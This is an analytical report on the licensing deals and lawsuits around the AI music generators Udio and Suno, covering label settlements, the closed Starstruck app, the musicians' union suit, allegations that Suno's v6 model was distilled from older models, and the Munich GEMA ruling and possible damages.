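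Warner followed on 19 November with a deal that also covers recordings and compositions. Warner Music Group (2025) gave no sum either, and did not mention compensation for past copying. The American Federation of Musicians, a union that is suing both labels, alleges that Warner received such compensation. The union has not seen the contracts and relies on press reports and the labels' public statements.

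Warner said users would be able to make remixes, covers and new songs with the voices and compositions of artists and songwriters "who choose to participate". Universal's announcement did not mention a choice, but Hu reports in *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck* that Universal's artists and songwriters also opt in, through their labels and publishers.

It is less clear whether an artist can refuse training. Warner said the choice covers what users may do with a voice or a song, and described the training material only as "licensed and authorized music". A label that owns a recording may be able to authorise training without asking the performer, depending on their contract. The union alleges that both labels licensed large parts of their catalogues for training, including training that Udio had already done. Udio might therefore train the app's model on an artist's recordings even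 if the artist declines to take part.

### What happened to users' songs

Udio stopped downloads as soon as it announced the Universal deal. Its chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, wrote on Reddit that "we hate the fact we cannot offer downloads right now" and apologised. Many paying customers appeared to leave, according to an Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

Udio then gave users 48 hours to save their work, starting at 11 a.m. Eastern time on 3 November. Under the old terms of service, users kept full ownership of anything they downloaded in that period and could use it commercially, according to VCPost's *Udio Users Scramble to Save Creations as Universal Settlement Forces Policy Shift* (2025). The window closed on 5 November, the same day Universal dropped its claims.

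Those terms bind only Udio and its users, so a songwriter can still object to the release of a saved track that repeats the melody of their song.

The old generator stayed online after the window closed, but users could no longer move their songs off the platform. Universal said Udio would add "fingerprinting, filtering, and other measures" to it. The companies did not explain these terms. Fingerprinting probably includes comparing uploaded audio with the labels' recordings, which Udio does with Audible Magic. Filtering presumably means blocking certain prompts or outputs.

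### How the licensed service will work

Udio plans to call the new service Starstruck. Most public information about it comes from a private webinar on 30 April 2026, in which Sanchez demonstrated the app to members of the music publisher Kobalt. Cherie Hu, founder of the research firm Water & Music, obtained a recording. Udio may have changed some details since then.

A subscriber will choose between two plans, Standard and Pro, which allow different numbers of creations per month. The subscriber then picks a participating artist, a song and one of four modes. Udio will not offer music that isn't linked to a particular artist.

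| Mode | What the user gets | What it takes from existing music |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | A known song as a different artist might perform it | The lyrics and music, and the second artist's style |
| Reimagine | Known lyrics with entirely new music | The lyrics, and an artist's style |
| Remix | A known recording in another genre or style | The recording and the composition in it |
| Create | The user's own lyrics in a chosen artist's voice | The voice |

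The Cover mode produces much the same thing that GEMA obtained from Suno, a familiar song in a new performance, but the songwriter has agreed to it and gets paid. Under American law this mode depends more on the songwriter's permission than on the label's, which may have given publishers a strong position in the negotiations. Kobalt's chief digital officer, Bob Bruderman, said at the webinar that songwriters would earn "significantly more" than they do from ordinary streaming.

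Udio will pay royalties each time a user presses "create". It can identify whom to pay because the user has named the artist and the song. Sanchez said at the webinar that it would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to trace how other recordings in the training data had influenced a track. A funk record that improved the model's drumming would therefore earn nothing when a user remixes somebody else's song. Udio may pay separately for training, but the terms of the Universal and Warner licences are secret.

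The user will not own the result. The new recording will belong to whoever holds the participating artist's rights, which could be a label, a publisher or the artist. It will also stay inside the app, and Sanchez described three measures to keep it there:

- Udio will encrypt the audio stream, which makes it harder to save as a file.
- It will put an inaudible watermark in every track.
- It will fingerprint the tracks, so that distributors and streaming services can compare new uploads with them and block any matches.

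A subscriber could play a Starstruck cover through a loudspeaker, record it on a phone and try to release it on Spotify through a distributor. Encryption can't prevent the recording, since the subscriber has to be able to hear the song. The distributor could recognise the track from its fingerprint, but only if it checks uploads against Udio's database. Hu points out that the security of the closed service therefore depends on other companies' willingness to help.

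Udio has already started to encrypt its streams. In July 2026 it adopted a commercial digital rights management system that works with Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's protection schemes, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026).

Universal was still developing the service with Udio in September 2026, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026). Universal had said that the new technology would be trained only on authorised and licensed music. It did not say whether Udio would build the new models from scratch or from the models the labels had sued over. The union alleges that the deals allow Udio to build them from the earlier models.

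### The argument over the closed service

The labels want to know what users make from their music and to collect money for it, which is much easier inside one app. A closed service also protects them from market dilution, because a track that never reaches Spotify can't take a share of Spotify's royalties. Artists may also be more willing to lend their voices if they know where the results can go. Sanchez defended the approach by saying that most rights holders and artists needed "a highly controlled ecosystem" to be comfortable with the technology, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*.

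Universal's Michael Nash has said that Suno's lack of interest in a closed service is an important point in the litigation against it. Around the same time, he told investors that AI was not materially diluting royalties. If that was right, dilution is currently a weak reason for a closed service, and payment and control over artists' voices are better ones.

Users object that they want to share what they make. Hu thinks the ban on sharing could make the service fail, because fans remix songs partly to post them and see how other people react. She quotes the artist and technologist Mat Dryhurst, who called pop music "a promise that you aren't listening alone". Her colleague Lenny Skolnik argues that SoundCloud and TikTok have revived many careers, and that a service which prevents sharing destroys the demand it depends on.

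Hu reports that the most popular tracks on Udio get about 100 plays a month, while those on Suno, which allows sharing, regularly get more than 200,000. She blames Udio's closed service for the collapse in listening there. The ban on downloads can't account for the whole gap, because Suno has 2 million paying subscribers and Udio has been neglecting its web version to concentrate on Starstruck. Play counts for Udio from before October 2025 would be better evidence of the ban's effect.

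Musicians who used Udio to make their own music have little use for an app whose output they can't release and don't own. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) reports that the users of AI generators include independent musicians and Grammy-winning producers. Independent artists can license their music to Starstruck because Udio signed deals in early 2026 with Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, and with the distributor Believe. But an app in which fans begin by choosing an artist is likely to favour artists who already have fans.

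Starstruck will also compete with Spotify, which is much larger. On 21 May 2026 Spotify and Universal announced a paid add-on that will let subscribers make AI covers and remixes of Universal's songs. Spotify has more than 290 million paying subscribers, so people could share their versions with a large audience without leaving the service.

### The musicians' union sues the labels

Universal promised that its Udio deal would bring in money for its "artists and songwriters" but did not mention session musicians, who play on other artists' recordings. On 5 June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner in New York, claiming that the labels had licensed its members' performances to AI companies without paying them. The case against Universal concerns Udio, and the case against Warner also covers Warner's separate deal with Suno.

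The union is suing for breach of contract, since the labels own the copyright in the recordings. The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) quotes the relevant clause, Article 21(a) of the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, which is the union's collective agreement with the record companies. If a label uses a recording "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement", it must pay the musicians as if they had originally made the recording for that purpose. The amount is set by whichever other union agreement covers the new purpose.

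If the union had an agreement that paid musicians $500 to record music for theme-park rides, a label that put an old album track into a ride would owe $500 to each musician who had played on it. For certain uses, such as video games, the contract instead gives musicians a percentage of the licensing revenue.

Universal asked the court on 5 August to dismiss the case. It argued that no union agreement covers AI training, so Article 21(a) has no rate to apply and the label owes nothing under it. The union's lawyer had conceded at a hearing on 21 July that no such rate or agreement exists. Judge Edgardo Ramos asked Universal why it shouldn't pay the people who made the music. He summarized Universal's position as being that the musicians may deserve a share but must negotiate for it, and Universal's lawyer agreed, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’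 union lawsuit*. Ramos compared AI training to sampling in rap, another new use that unions and labels had resolved by bargaining.

The two sides are already negotiating a new collective agreement and have exchanged proposals on AI. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music asks court to dismiss US musicians’ lawsuit* reported that Warner therefore accuses the union of seeking a "judicial thumb on the negotiation scales". The union replies that it had to go to court because the contract has no arbitration procedure.

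Universal seems to have the better argument on payment, given what the union conceded. But Article 21(a) also requires a label to tell the union which recordings it has licensed, to whom and for what purpose. A label can provide that information without a rate, so the missing rate is a poor reason to withhold it. The information would also help the union negotiate, because the union could work out how many of its members' recordings the AI companies are using.

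The union also argues that AI tracks may end up on streaming services or in films, for which the contract already sets rates. That argument is weaker for Udio, because its closed service does not allow downloads. The union's complaint states that Udio lets users market their tracks on services such as Spotify, but it cites the labels' complaint of 6 October 2025, which predates the ban on downloads.

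The union also points out that in 2024 the labels accused Udio and Suno of flooding the market with AI music that would "substantially dilute the royalty pools paid out to artists". The accusation is embarrassing for the labels, but it doesn't help interpret a clause about pay rates.

The union filed its opposition to the labels' motions on 4 September. Ramos was still considering the motions in mid-September and had put discovery on hold, according to *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026). If he lets the case continue, the labels may have to hand over their agreements with Udio and Suno. The union could then find out what the AI companies paid, though a court might keep the figures from the public.

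### What the deals can prove in court

The settlements left open whether training on recordings without permission is lawful. Udio still argues that its training was fair use, and Universal is still suing Suno over the same kind of copying. The deals don't bind Sony, which is continuing its own lawsuit. Moon noted that Sony is the only major label without a Udio licence.

Sony could nevertheless use the deals as evidence under the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. It could argue that developers now pay for permission to train on music, and that Udio deprived it of that payment by copying its recordings without asking. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost licence fees as market harm in the cases over books, but the market for music licences has grown considerably since they ruled in June 2025.

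The objection is that the argument is circular. If a training licence for Sony's recordings would have cost Udio $10 million, Sony lost that sum only if the training was not fair use. A judge who counts that sum as harm when deciding whether the use was fair has therefore already assumed that it was not.

Judge Eumi Lee had a similar concern in 2025, when she denied the music publishers suing Anthropic a pretrial order against it. She refused partly because they wanted her to define "a licensing market for AI training" while the question of fair use "remains unsettled", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all*. She was deciding whether the publishers faced irreparable harm, so her remark is not a ruling on the fourth fair use factor.

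Sony can point to companies that pay, but the Universal and Warner settlements are weak evidence of what training is worth, because Udio may have paid mainly to end the lawsuits. American rules of evidence also restrict the use of a settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid. Sony could answer that it cites the deals only to show that a market exists.

The later licences are more useful to Sony because Merlin, Kobalt and Believe apparently had no lawsuits against Udio to settle. In June 2026 the National Music Publishers' Association, a trade body, announced an industry-wide licence with Udio. Its president, David Israelite, called it the first to "value songs and sound recordings equally" in AI training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers strike AI licensing deals with Udio and KLAY*. In September, Universal Music Group (2026) also announced a multi-year licence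 for the AI audio company ElevenLabs, which plans an app for remixes and mashups.

Udio could reply that these licences cover much more than training. A remix reuses an existing recording, a cover reuses a composition, and an artist's voice may have legal protection under state law. Udio would probably need permission for these uses even if it needed none for training. The licence fees for Starstruck therefore don't show what a developer would pay just to train a model that produces new songs. The publishers' deal is better evidence of that price, because it apparently puts a value on training itself.

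All these companies also negotiated without knowing how the courts would rule. A developer that thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of losing a fair use case may reasonably buy a licence, even if it would refuse to pay after a court ruled in its favour. The deals show that a market exists while the law is uncertain. If the Supreme Court held that training on recordings was fair use, Udio might stop paying for training but keep paying for remixes, covers and voices.

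## Warner's licence to Suno

Six days after Warner announced its deal with Udio, it settled with Suno on much looser terms. Suno's paying subscribers can still download the songs they make and release them elsewhere. Suno agreed to replace its models with new ones trained on licensed music, and launched the replacements, called v6, in September 2026. Universal and Sony allege that v6 still draws on their recordings through the older models. Neither has reached a deal with Suno, and the main reason seems to be that Suno allows downloads.

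### What the companies announced

Warner Music Group and Suno announced the deal on 25 November 2025 (Warner Music Group, 2025). It ended Warner's lawsuit, but the companies did not say whether Suno had paid for its past copying, what the licence costs, or whether Warner had taken a stake in Suno. They did say that Suno had bought Songkick, a service for finding concerts, from Warner. Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that advised Suno, described the purchase as part of the same transaction, so the price could include some of the settlement money.

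The companies made four main promises:

- Suno would launch licensed models in 2026 and withdraw its existing ones at that point.
- Free users would be able to play and share their songs but not download them.
- Paying users would have a monthly download limit and could pay for more.
- Artists and songwriters would decide whether new AI songs could use their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions.

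Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, told users in *A new chapter in music creation* that there would be an exception for Suno Studio, the company's most advanced tool, where downloads would stay unlimited.

The download limits can do little about market dilution. Michael Nash's figure of 60,000 AI uploads a day comes to 1.8 million a month, and Suno's 2 million paying subscribers would exceed that if each released one song a month. The limits may do more to hinder streaming fraudsters, who upload tracks in bulk. In January Deezer said that up to 85 per cent of streams on fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent. But a fraudster could pay for extra downloads or use Studio.

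As with Udio, it is unclear whether Warner's artists can refuse to let Suno train on their recordings, because the choice they were promised concerns what appears in new songs. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said Warner had "basically figured out which music to hand over" for training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). According to Boisvert's *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (2026), neither company has disclosed how many songs were involved or whether artists could opt out. Artists at the distributor Believe seem to have more say. Believe signed with Suno in September 2026, and only music from its participating artists and labels will go into the models, according to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*.

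Warner can license a recording it owns, but not necessarily the composition if the song's writers belong to GEMA. Warner also has a publishing business, but the announcement mentions compositions only as something songwriters may choose to make available for new songs. It does not explain who cleared the compositions in the training recordings. Suno could therefore have trained v6 entirely on licensed recordings and still need to rely on fair use or get a separate licence for some of the compositions.

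### How the terms differ from Udio's

| | Suno, under the Warner deal | Udio, under the Universal and Warner deals |
|---|---|---|
| Can users download songs? | Paying users can, up to a monthly limit | No |
| What do artists opt into? | New songs that use their voices, likenesses or compositions | Covers, remixes and new songs based on their work or voices |
| What is licensed? | Music that Warner selected for training, plus the work of artists who opt in | Recordings and compositions from both labels |
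| What happened to the old models? | Suno announced their retirement for the day v6 launched | The old generator stayed online without downloads |
| Who owns a new song? | The paying subscriber, according to Suno | The participating artist's rights holder |

Ownership gives Suno's subscribers less than the word suggests, because under the terms of service Suno assigns them whatever rights it has in a song but does not promise that the song has any copyright.

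Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, explained the deal by citing Suno's fast growth in users and revenue. He also said that AI companies should reflect the value of music "on and off platform". Suno now warns subscribers in its terms that rights holders may be entitled to collect revenue when a Suno song appears on other services. If Warner receives some of what Suno songs earn on Spotify, dilution would cost it less than it costs Universal, because Warner would recover part of its lost royalties. Neither Warner nor Suno has confirmed such an arrangement. In *On… Suno, Songkick, and a Reddit Revolt*, Tim Ingham, the founder of Music Business Worldwide, suggested that Kyncl was also motivated by the risk of restricting Western AI companies too heavily. Reddit users had predicted that a Chinese model would fill the gap.

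### The v6 models

Suno took more than nine months to deliver the licensed models. In the meantime it kept selling access to the old ones, and in March 2026 it released another, version 5.5. The v6 generation, which consists of v6, the less predictable v6-wild and the free v6-mini, followed on 9 September. Brody gave the same date for retiring all previous models, which would include versions 3.5 and 4, the two GEMA had tested. Customers cannot use a retired model, but Suno can still keep its parameters.

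Brody said Suno trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data from its predecessors, with nothing from Universal or Sony. He said the model drew on licensed music, user data and, most important in his view, what Suno's team had learned from developing and tuning earlier models. The licensed music at launch seems to have come mainly from Warner. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) mentions only Warner's music as training data and says Suno was still adding BMG's and Believe's. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* criticised Suno for not disclosing which catalogues it had used or how much of them.

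All of this comes from Suno, and no outsider has published an examination of v6's training data. An earlier leak revealed that Suno had scraped music and podcasts from YouTube, Deezer and other platforms for its previous models, according to Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner*.

### Did Suno pass the old recordings on to v6?

Universal and Sony object to Brody's second and third ingredients and call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". In the lawsuit they filed nine days after the launch, they accuse Suno of knowledge distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce what an older one has learned (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*). Suno could, for example, have had v5 generate a million songs and then trained v6 on them. v6 would then acquire much of v5's musical ability without anyone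 copying a Universal recording to train it.

The labels base their accusation on Suno's public remarks. Brody had said that user data went into v6, and the labels take this to include songs users generated with the old models, according to Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026). Schwarzkopp also reports that Shulman told a *Billboard* podcast that v6 builds on the outputs of earlier versions. That would be close to an admission, but the report is a German paraphrase of a spoken remark, and a model can build on outputs in several ways.

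Suno called the allegations fundamentally wrong in fact and law. It said it had trained v6 on licensed content, on interactions with users, including their contributions and preferences, and on its team's accumulated knowledge. In *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors*, Schwarzkopp (2026) treated this as confirmation that Suno had trained v6 on the outputs of older versions, but "contributions" could mean generated songs, lyrics, prompts or uploads. At the launch, Suno had described the user data more narrowly, as preference data and not uploaded audio. Under Suno's terms of service, users permit it to train on the songs they generate, but this does not show that it did so.

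Preference data works differently from the million-song example. Suno generates two songs for each request and records signs of which one the user liked better. By itself, a choice between two songs contains far too little information to convey a recording. But to learn why users preferred one song, Suno presumably has to analyse the audio of both, which the old models generated. It could do this by training a separate program to score songs and then adjusting v6 to earn higher scores. That would teach v6 what listeners enjoy without training it to imitate particular songs. If Suno instead trained v6 directly on the songs users preferred, it would have done much of what the labels allege.

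Proof of distillation would not automatically win the labels their case. The phrase about the poisoned tree refers to a rule of American criminal procedure that excludes evidence that police found through an unlawful search, and copyright law has no general rule of that kind. Section 114(b) also permits imitations, so Suno could copy the old models' songs for v6 without infringing the labels' recordings, as long as those songs consisted entirely of new sounds.

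The labels could try to show that v6 itself contains parts of their recordings, or that the old outputs do, which they did not claim in the first case. Arguing that v6 resulted from the original copying would be more promising. If Suno copied the labels' recordings partly to develop later products, Judge Saylor could count competition from v6 as part of the market harm when he decides whether that copying was fair use. But if he holds that training the old models was fair use, the labels will struggle to explain why learning from those models was unlawful.

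Songwriters could have a stronger claim on the same facts. If Suno's training files for v6 included a song generated by v4 that repeats the melody of "Daddy Cool", Suno would have copied the composition again, even if the sounds were new. v6 could also memorise the melody without having been trained on Boney M.'s recording. Under the Munich court's reasoning, that would make v6 another unlawful copy of the composition.

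### What evidence would settle it

Suno's training code would show whether v6 started with random parameters or an older model's parameters, and whether Suno trained it to match an older model's predictions. Brody's phrase "from scratch" suggests random parameters, but a model that starts with random parameters can still learn from songs generated by another model.

The training files would show whether those songs were included. The audio fingerprinting that found the labels' recordings in Suno's older data would find any that remained, but it would probably miss generated songs, because their sounds are new, so experts would have to compare the files with the songs Suno stores for its users. They would also need the records of how Suno used its preference data. Experts could measure how much the old songs mattered by training two small models, one with those songs and one without, and comparing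 the results. Suno has asked Saylor to pause the case in which the labels would request this evidence.

Testing v6 from outside is less informative. In a separate class action over artists' identities, led by the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell, the plaintiffs allege that v6 produced a Detroit techno track when they entered the name "Carl Craig" (송, 2026, *수노 v6 “라이선스 음악만 학습” 내세웠지만…이름 넣자 스타일 모방곡 나왔다는 주장*). Suno denies imitating artists' styles. Craig is a well-known Detroit techno producer, so a system could link his name to the genre from text alone. The result casts some doubt on Brody's assurance to Axios that Suno blocks requests for songs in the likeness of known artists, but it is weak evidence of whose audio v6 was trained on. A close match with the sound of a specific Universal recording would be much stronger evidence.

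### Why Universal and Sony have not settled

In January 2026 Universal's Nash objected that users of an open service take an artist's work and brand and create tracks that "compete with the artist on other platforms". Asked whether this was why Universal had no deal with Suno, he said he had to be careful because of the lawsuit, but that if the question were rhetorical he "would say yes", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over ‘walled gardens’* (2026).

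Paul Sinclair, Suno's chief music officer and a former Warner executive, replied in February with a post titled "Open Studios, not walled gardens". He argued that streaming would not exist if the industry had locked music into closed systems. Streaming is an odd example, since Spotify's subscribers can't export its songs as ordinary audio files. His examples of bedroom producers and platforms built on users' own videos were more convincing, because people did gain an audience by sharing what they had made.

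For the next phase of its partnerships, Suno plans to add "opt-in experiences" built around individual artists, which is close to what Universal wants, while keeping its open generator. The singer Ali Gatie already lets fans change the lyrics and production of his songs on Suno. Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with “music industry partners”* (2026) points out that Udio won Universal over by giving up its general song generator, whereas Suno wants to keep both products. This is presumably why Universal is still suing Suno.

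On 7 April 2026 the *Financial Times* cited anonymous sources who said that Universal's talks with Suno had made little progress and that Sony had not reached a deal either, because the labels rejected Suno's way of distributing AI music. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno’s licensing talks with major labels in limbo* (2026) relayed a comment from one person involved, who saw "no path forward with the current proposal". Suno replied only that it wanted to work cooperatively with the industry. AI Law Wiki's *News UMG Sony Suno Settlement Impasse April 2026* (2026) lists fees and equity as further obstacles, but this account is second-hand and neither side has confirmed it.

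### The fight over Warner's terms

Universal and Sony have also tried to obtain Suno's contract with Warner through the court, to use as evidence of a licensing market under the fourth fair use factor. Magistrate Judge Levenson refused on 6 April, calling the contract's relevance "marginal", according to Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony must be allowed to see Warner’s deal with Suno*. The labels objected to his decision in UMG and Sony's *Plaintiffs Objection to the Magistrate Judges April 6 2026 Discovery Ruling* (2026). As an alternative to disclosure, they proposed barring Suno from arguing that no viable licensing market exists. No ruling on the objection had been reported by early December.

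The alternative seems fair, because the labels would struggle to rebut a claim about the market without seeing its most relevant contract. Seeing the contract would also help them commercially, since it would show them what Warner accepted. Courts can limit that advantage by letting only outside lawyers read a document.

According to Music In Africa's *Suno opposes disclosure of Warner Music deal in AI copyright case*, Suno answered that a settlement with one rights holder after long litigation does not show that a licensing market exists, or that Suno could license enough music for a state-of-the-art generator. The second point has become difficult to maintain since the launch of v6, which Suno calls its best model yet and says it made without recordings from Universal or Sony. If licensed music was enough for v6, the labels can argue that Suno could have bought licences from the start.

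Suno could reply that v6 is good because of what it learned from years of running the older models. Brody came close to this when he said that much of what improves a model is not its training data. But the more Suno credits the older models, the more it supports the labels' claim that v6 benefits from the original copying. Suno would be safer crediting general engineering knowledge, which copyright does not protect, than the older models' songs.

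### What Suno's valuation changes

Suno raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion days before the Warner deal, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. On 3 June 2026 it announced another $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Bond Capital, according to SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI music startup Suno AI raises over $400M* (2026). The valuation had more than doubled in about six months and was 18 times the $300 million in annual recurring revenue Suno had reported in February.

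Investors made this investment less than two weeks after Universal and Sony asked to add more than 61,000 recordings to their lawsuit. The theoretical maximum damages for those recordings were about $9 billion, well above the value of the whole company. The investors evidently did not expect Suno to have to pay close to that much. They may have expected it to win on fair use or to settle, so the valuation does not show how they thought the court would rule.

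The money lets Suno keep litigating for years, which reduces the pressure to accept a closed service. It may also have made a settlement more expensive if the labels did ask for equity, because the value of a 5 per cent stake rose from about $120 million in November 2025 to $270 million by June. Universal and Sony can cite that increase as evidence of the value their recordings helped to create. Suno, in turn, has more to lose by giving up the downloads that many of its subscribers pay for.

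## What the courts can order and what the rights holders want to license

The Munich court granted GEMA four prohibitions against Suno, a right to information about Suno's revenue and a declaration that Suno owes damages. It has not yet ordered Suno to pay a specific sum, apart from legal costs. The American labels could in theory win more than $9 billion, but the actual award would probably be far smaller. In both countries, the remedies matter mainly because they affect how much Suno would pay for a licence and which conditions it would accept.

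### The Munich orders

LG München I prohibited Suno from doing four things with the six songs without GEMA's consent:

- copying them in the United States to train a music generator
- storing them in a model in Germany
- communicating them to the public in Germany by offering such a model, or an application that uses one
- copying the reworked versions in GEMA's six recordings and communicating those to the public

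For each future violation, the court can fine Suno up to €250,000 or order detention of up to six months. GEMA would have to apply for a fine, and the money would go to the German state.

The court's orders against Suno cover six songs, so Complete Music Update overstated them when it wrote that Suno in effect has to stop using GEMA's entire repertoire unless it gets a licence. The court's reasoning would help GEMA with other songs, but GEMA would still have to show that Suno's model can reproduce them.

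The orders refer to versions 3.5 and 4, which Suno said it would retire in September 2026. German courts normally extend an injunction to later conduct that is the same in substance, so Suno could also violate it with a newer model that contained "Rasputin". GEMA would first have to get that model to output the song.

The orders on damages and information cover only "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA apparently did not ask for either order on the two Alphaville songs. This is probably because Frank Mertens, who co-wrote both, had not signed the supplementary agreement on AI rights that GEMA made with the other songwriters or their representatives. His two co-writers authorised GEMA, only days before the hearing, to seek the prohibitions.

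Suno must tell GEMA how many infringing acts it committed and how much it earned from them. For the acts in Germany, the duty goes back to 1 July 2023. Suno released its test version that month. The court set no starting date for the American training.

GEMA nearly had no right to information about that training. In the United States, a party gets such information through discovery, which is part of court procedure. In Germany, copyright law gives the copyright owner a separate claim to it. The Munich court followed German procedure but applied American copyright law, so GEMA would have had neither discovery nor the German claim. The judges instead based a right to the information on the German principle of good faith.

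GEMA may also announce the result in a quarter-page notice in the weekend edition of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, at Suno's expense, within six weeks of the judgment becoming final. According to PPC Land, the judges reasoned that the ruling affects every author whose work a developer has used for training.

### An American injunction from a German court

American law does not automatically entitle a copyright owner to an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange*, a patent case from 2006, the Supreme Court held that a claimant must show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money is not an adequate remedy, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that the order would not harm the public interest. American courts also use this test in copyright cases. The Munich judges thought they could apply it because they sometimes have to weigh fairness under German law too, for example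 when an injunction over a patent would be disproportionately harsh.

The judges found the harm irreparable because nobody can undo the past copying and distribution, and because GEMA does not know how many other outputs resemble the songs. Damages would compensate only for past harm. Suno could avoid the injunction by taking a licence, and the public would still have other music generators. Suno argued that the issue was moot, but the judges answered that a defendant who stops voluntarily must prove that it is not reasonably likely to start again, and Suno had not tried to prove this.

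The judges were worried about future outputs, but the American part of the injunction prohibits only copying for training. A model that has already memorised "Rasputin" could keep producing it for users in America without violating that part.

GEMA's willingness to license also weakens the case for an injunction, since a court could instead order Suno to pay what a licence would cost. The Munich judges replied that a licence settles its duration, territory and type as well as the fee. In *eBay*, the US Supreme Court refused to treat willingness to license as an automatic bar to an injunction, so the Munich result is possible under American law, though an American judge might well have awarded only money.

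When the judges weighed the hardships, they also wrote that Suno had *knowingly* broken the American ban on bypassing access controls. They should not have held this against Suno, because their fair use analysis had left open whether the company had made an honest mistake.

The injunction's wording gives it extraterritorial effect, as Bristows says, but GEMA would struggle to enforce it in America. No treaty obliges American courts to enforce German judgments, and state laws on foreign judgments generally cover final awards of money, not injunctions or fines, so a final German award of damages would be easier to collect. An American judge could still choose to respect the injunction, but would probably hesitate to restrict training in America on the basis of a foreign court's view of fair use, especially while Judge Saylor is considering the same defence.

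GEMA has more power over Suno's business in Germany. The Munich court can impose fines for violations committed anywhere, including in America, and the German authorities could try to collect the fines from any assets Suno has in Germany.

### Appeal and enforcement

Suno said after the ruling that it might appeal, but no appeal had been reported by early December 2026. The deadline in Germany is one month after the losing side receives the full written judgment, which was available by mid-August. So Suno has probably either appealed without publicity or let the judgment become final. An appeal seems much more likely because the company strongly disagrees with the ruling.

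GEMA can enforce the orders before a higher court rules if it posts security for each one. The four prohibitions require €150,000 each, the orders on information and damages €70,000 together, and the newspaper notice €10,000. The total is €680,000, plus 110 per cent of any legal fees and costs GEMA wants to collect. The security protects Suno, because if a higher court overturns a judgment, the claimant must compensate the defendant for any loss caused by enforcing it. If GEMA stopped Suno from serving German users for a year and then lost the appeal, it could owe much more than €150,000.

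It is unclear whether GEMA has posted any of this security, or whether Suno has changed or blocked its service in Germany because of the ruling. Suno has retired versions 3.5 and 4, but that is not good evidence that it is complying, since it had already promised Warner in 2025 to replace its old models.

### How much could the labels win?

American copyright owners can claim their actual losses and the infringer's profits, or choose statutory damages instead. Statutory damages ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but a court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful and as little as $200 if it was innocent. Music Business Worldwide calculated the maximum for the original 560 recordings at around $84 million. For the 60,202 recordings in the second lawsuit against Suno, the maximum is about $9.03 billion.

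| Amount | 560 recordings | 60,202 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| $200 each (innocent infringement) | $112,000 | $12.0 million |
| $750 each (ordinary minimum) | $420,000 | $45.2 million |
| $30,000 each (ordinary maximum) | $16.8 million | $1.81 billion |
| $150,000 each (wilful infringement) | $84 million | $9.03 billion |
| $2,500 per act of circumvention, assuming one act per recording | $1.4 million | $150.5 million |

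The last row is a separate claim. If the labels won both claims at the maximum rate, Suno would owe about $9.18 billion in the second case.

The actual awards could be lower than these maximums. If the training was fair use, the labels get nothing for infringement. If it was not, they still have to prove that they own each recording and, in general, that they registered it before the infringement began. The 560 recordings included Warner's, so the maximum in the first case is probably lower now that Warner has settled. The law also treats all parts of a compilation as one work, so Suno could argue that each album counts only once. That argument is weaker for tracks the labels also released individually.

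A court can award the maximum of $150,000 per work only if the infringement was wilful. Suno can argue that it reasonably believed training was fair use, because American courts had not yet ruled on generative AI when it built its first models. Its efforts to get round YouTube's cipher could count against it.

Juries sometimes award large sums. In 2019 a jury in Virginia ordered the internet provider Cox to pay record companies and music publishers $1 billion, almost $100,000 for each of about 10,000 works. An appeals court overturned the award in 2024.

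Anthropic's settlement with book authors is probably a better guide to what a company will pay. It came to roughly $3,000 per book, or 2 per cent of the statutory maximum. At the same rate, Suno would pay about $181 million for 60,202 recordings. But Anthropic settled after a judge had ruled against it over its library of pirated books, and no American judge has yet ruled that Suno infringed anything.

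GEMA did not claim statutory damages in Munich. Such damages would have been at most $600,000 for four songs, so a continuing share of Suno's revenue could be worth far more to GEMA.

### What the collecting societies want

GEMA says its lawsuits aim to secure a licence fee for songwriters and publishers, and that it does not want to stop AI companies from using its members' music. It introduced an AI licence in September 2024, four months before it sued Suno.

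Under the terms in GEMA's *Two components*, a company that offers a music generator in Germany would pay 30 per cent of its net income from the generator, wherever the training took place. GEMA includes subscription fees in net income, so the term presumably means revenue after certain deductions rather than profit. Services that earn little or nothing would pay a minimum royalty linked to the amount of music they generate.

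Suno reported $300 million in annual recurring revenue in February 2026. It does not publish its German revenue, but assuming that Germany accounts for 5 per cent of the total and that GEMA's rate applies to all of that share, Suno would owe GEMA $4.5 million a year. The disclosure order could give GEMA some of the missing figures.

The second component covers later uses of the generated songs, such as streaming them or playing them in a shop. GEMA wants songwriters to receive at least as much from these uses as they would from music written entirely by people.

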